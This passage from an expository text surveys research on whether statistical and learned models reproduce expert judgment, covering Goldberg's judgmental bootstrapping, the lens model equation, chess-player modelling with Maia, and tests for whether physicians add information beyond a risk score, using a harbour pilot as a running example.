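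Finally, an oracle never asks questions or volunteers information, but a person can do both. When a machine asks a pilot whether a turn is safe, she may ask how many tugs are available, or mention a cable that its questions had not covered. She can also choose better examples than the machine can. If she knows that it is trying to find the maximum number of warning signs she would accept, and her maximum is five, she can tell it that she would allow a manoeuvre with five signs and stop one with six. Those two examples are enough to classify all 1,024 cases, whereas the machine might have needed four questions of its own.

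## How much of expert judgment a fixed model reproduces

If a pilot's verdicts follow a simple enough rule, a machine can learn all of them from a few answers. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether people's judgments follow such rules. In many of their studies, a short formula built to imitate people's judgments was more accurate than the people themselves. Recent research on writing, chess and medicine has found more in people's judgments that such formulas miss.

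### Formulas that beat the clinicians they copy

*Judgmental bootstrapping* means replacing a person with a statistical model of her past judgments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried it on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

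For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores, choosing the weights that best matched that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Of the 29 formulas, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the formulas were more accurate 72% of the time. Experts at the time had believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum should miss.

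A model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert because people apply their own rules inconsistently. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, while a formula always gives it the same rating. Suppose a pilot's rule gives the right verdict on 95% of manoeuvres, but on a random 5% she slips and gives the opposite verdict. She is then right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. A machine that had learned her rule would predict her verdict 95% of the time and would also be right 95% of the time, because it would not slip. The machine in an earlier example predicted the pilot equally well but was right only 86% of the time, because its errors in predicting her were independent of her mistakes.

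A formula also loses whatever a weighted sum cannot express. Psychologists compare the gain and the loss with the *lens model equation*:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the correlation between a person's judgments and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the truth, and Rₛ measures how well a second weighted sum, her formula, predicts her judgments. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is positive if she has some valid insight that her formula lacks. Replacing her with her formula removes the second term and raises Rₛ to 1, so r becomes G × Rₑ.

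For Goldberg's average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The first term is then 0.24 and the second 0.05, and the formula scores 0.31. Compared with the psychologist, the formula gained about 0.07 from perfect consistency and lost about 0.05 from the missing insight.

Averaging several experts' judgments can also remove random error. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. A port with several pilots might therefore do better to average their verdicts than to model one of them, though every pilot would have to judge every manoeuvre. A simple formula that researchers had derived from actual diagnoses did better than both, at 0.44. A machine with good records of what happened to ships should learn from those records as well as from the pilot, since copying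 her consistently also copies any mistake in her rule.

### Whether expertise narrows the gap

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, and the formulas that imitated them correlated 0.64. The formulas' advantage was 0.11 in the 200 tasks performed by novices but only 0.01 in the 27 performed by experts. C, the correlation between what linear formulas miss in the judgments and what they miss in the truth, averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that the experts used patterns or facts that their formulas lacked.

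The formulas also had a smaller advantage when people had to find out or estimate the relevant facts for themselves (0.05) than when researchers supplied them (0.10). This is a reason for caution about Goldberg's result, because those psychologists never met the patients and so could not use any skill they had at noticing how a patient speaks.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a later review, is less favourable to experts. It covers only tasks that resembled real decisions and excludes studies in which people received feedback. Formulas again did better overall, with no clear evidence that their advantage depended on expertise. In one included study, two groups of clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests beat their own formulas by 0.17 and 0.14. Students given the same task beat theirs by 0.19, so expertise does not explain that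 exception.

A formula that beats an expert need not contain her skill. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presents evidence that formulas beat clinical intuition even when every fact has the same weight. Such a formula contains very little of anyone's judgment beyond which facts count and in which direction. Goldberg also describes an experiment in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour, under a rule deliberately chosen so that no weighted sum could express it. After training, one person's judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with the right answers. A weighted sum fitted to those judgments was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89, even though it could not have contained the rule.

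A machine deciding whether to defer to the pilot can ignore whether the formula has captured her skill, as long as the formula keeps outperforming her. But if conditions change, a formula that succeeded without her rule may fail in cases where her rule would still work.

### Judgments that resist being written down

Formulas like Goldberg's need facts that someone has already turned into numbers. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied judgments of whole texts, such as whether reviewers accept a paper, programmers adopt a piece of code or readers vote for a story. They assembled 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, and built three predictors for each task:

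- The first uses only computer programs, which might run a piece of code to see whether it passes its tests.
- The second adds written criteria, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. A language model scores each text on them.
- The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgments.

If we pick one successful and one unsuccessful text at random, guessing will rank the successful one higher half the time. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the predictor with written criteria did so 66.5% of the time and the trained model 79.2%. These results are 16.5 and 29.2 points better than chance, so the predictor with written criteria achieved 57% of the trained model's improvement over chance.

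By this measure, written criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Results varied more between individual tasks than between fields, and in some mathematics and coding tasks the criteria missed more than a quarter of it. Humour was easier to put into words than Spangher and colleagues had expected. Written criteria, such as whether a joke misdirects the listener before a reveal, captured about 85% of predictable votes on Reddit jokes, although programs alone could check only a small part of this.

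Better criteria would have raised the scores, but Spangher and colleagues estimated that the gains would be limited. Increasing the number of criteria for the Reddit stories from 8 to 144 raised the score from 60.7% to 66.5%, and they estimated that adding more would not raise it above 66.8%. They estimated that perfecting the wording would add at most 5 points in any task, and an ideal language model to apply the criteria about 3. Two people then read the texts that the trained model rated much more highly than the criteria did. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, which are easy to spot but hard to specify.

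When the two predictors picked different papers from the same group, the trained model picked the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the other predictor did.

Experts cannot put some of their judgment into words, but a trained model can still capture part of it. A judgment rule could therefore be a hidden type even if no expert can write hers down. The rule might exist as billions of numbers inside a trained model, and a machine could apply it without anyone being able to say what it is. So a machine may not have to keep asking a pilot for her verdicts just because she cannot explain them.

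The percentages are shares of what the trained model could predict, and that model was far from perfect. Some of what it missed was noise or personal taste, and some may have been shared judgment that it failed to learn. "85% articulable" therefore does not mean that written criteria contain 85% of an expert's judgment. Spangher and colleagues also say that they have not shown the gap to be tacit knowledge as philosophers understand it. They took the criteria from existing collections or had language models propose them, and an experienced editor might have written better ones. The records are also imperfect, because programmers sometimes reject good code when their project has other priorities.

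Most of these judgments also differ from a pilot's because they have no independent right answer. A story is popular if readers vote for it, but a manoeuvre that a pilot calls safe may still sink the ship. A model that predicted her judgments perfectly would make the same mistake.

Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before relying on written instructions. Written criteria will probably do if the gap is small, but a large gap means the criteria leave out more of what people want, so developers should be more cautious about optimising a system for them. When no learning method can recover the missing judgment, they suggest leaving the decision to people, though they call this speculative. One of their examples is a genuine love letter. People keep changing what counts as one, partly so that nobody can produce one by rule, so a fixed model would soon be out of date.

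### Predicting one player's next move

A port would need to model a particular pilot rather than a crowd. Researchers have tried to model individuals in online chess, where some players leave records of thousands of games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the moves of people at different skill levels. The networks matched 46% to 52% of human moves, while leading chess engines, which are built to find the best move, matched at most 46%.

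*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) then adjusted Maia to particular players. For players with 20,000 recorded games, this raised the share of matching moves from 52% to 58%. The 58% may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned their method on the same players. A personal model also needed about 5,000 games to improve on the general one. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduced this to 20 games by starting from models of similar players, but the improvement was only about 2 percentage points. A similar method might help model a pilot who has just joined a port and has few recorded manoeuvres.

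A 58% match does not mean that the model has 58% of the player's skill. If she chooses between two openings on a whim, even a perfect model of her will guess wrong half the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual measure because it ignores this natural variation. A high match can also overstate the model's skill. A program that copies a grandmaster for 39 moves and gives away its queen on the 40th has matched 97.5% of the moves and will probably lose.

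The personal chess models were also good at predicting their own accuracy, which is more useful for a machine that can ask questions. A machine with a similarly reliable model of a pilot could use it to choose which manoeuvres to ask her about, but it would need another way to find out whether she was likely to be right.

### Testing whether the expert adds anything

An expert's predictions may contain information that a machine lacks, even if the machine predicts outcomes better. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. In their model, X is what the records contain, U is anything else the expert observes, and Y is the outcome. An algorithm can use only X. If the expert has no useful U, her prediction adds no information about Y once X is known.

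The test pairs cases that have the same recorded facts and swaps the expert's predictions for them. If she relied only on those facts, the swap should improve accuracy about as often as it reduces it. If the swap nearly always reduces accuracy, she must have told the cases apart using information outside the records.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians had to decide whom to admit to hospital. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or would have met their third condition, which was returning to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. A few simple rules based on the score compare with the physicians as follows:

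| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with bad outcomes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The physicians made the fewest correct decisions, mostly because they were cautious and admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission. But in 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions would have changed the number of mistakes. The swap would have added mistakes in 42 of those pairs and removed them in two, whereas we would expect about 22 of each by chance. The physicians evidently knew something that the score left out, possibly whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse.

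This gives a machine that uses the score a reason to ask physicians for their opinion, but not enough reason to defer to them, since a rule that combined their opinion with the score might do better than either alone. The hospital could also start recording blood thinners, and the physicians might then have less to add.

The test treats expertise as private information, so it has the same limitation as the off-switch game in which both players make observations. If a pilot and a machine see the same pictures and X is everything in them, the pilot will add nothing by this test, no matter how much better she reads them than the machine does.

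Alur and colleagues mention a variation that avoids the problem, in which X is the prediction of a particular algorithm. The test then checks whether the pilot can tell safe manoeuvres from unsafe ones when the algorithm gives them the same chance of being safe, so her better reading of the pictures would now count. A port could run both versions. If she adds something to the algorithm's prediction but nothing to the full pictures, the port should improve the algorithm. If she adds something to both, it should look for the facts that only she observes. The port could also run the second version separately for different kinds of manoeuvre to learn where her verdict is most useful.

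The test has practical limits too. It needs pairs of nearly identical cases, which are hard to find when a case is an X-ray with thousands of details. It also assumes that the expert's decision does not affect the outcome. A physician who admits a patient may make urgent treatment more likely, although at these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on the treatment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies a similar test to college advisers and explains why this assumption matters. If students whom an adviser chose to help did unusually well or badly, the adviser may have picked them for good reasons, or the help may have changed their results, for better or worse. The researchers recommend checking what the advisers knew, for instance by reading their notes.

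### Cases that are missing from the record

All these studies mainly measure performance on the kinds of cases that people have already judged. Goldberg's "new" patients, for example, came from the same hospitals and clinics as the patients used to fit the formulas. The results are therefore a good guide to how well a fixed model would reproduce expert judgment in a routine manoeuvre in a familiar harbour, but a much weaker guide when the harbour has never received that kind of ship.

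The chess model Maia was trained on games by players rated up to about 1900, and its predictions became less accurate for stronger players. Above that level, engines not designed to imitate people began to predict human moves about as well as Maia did.

An average can also hide failures on rare cases. If 2% of the manoeuvres in a log took place in gales, a model could match the pilot on the other 98% and be wrong in every gale. Scoring the gale manoeuvres separately helps, but there may be too few of them. If the log contains 20 and the model matched the pilot on all of them, the port still could not safely rule out a mismatch rate of one in seven, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of matching her on all 20.

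The port also cannot assume that a model that agrees with the pilot has learned her reasons. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, points out that similar actions can come from different reasoning. For example, a model might have learned to stop ships whenever the harbour lights are on, because in the log the lights were on only in bad weather. It would agree with the pilot until someone left the lights on in clear weather.

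None of this shows that the pilot would do better in an unfamiliar case, since her record there is as short as the model's. The port could collect evidence by having both judge the same rare emergencies in a simulator, if it could establish the right answers independently. Until then, evidence that the model beats her on ordinary manoeuvres is a reason to let it handle those, but doesn't show which of them should decide in a gale.
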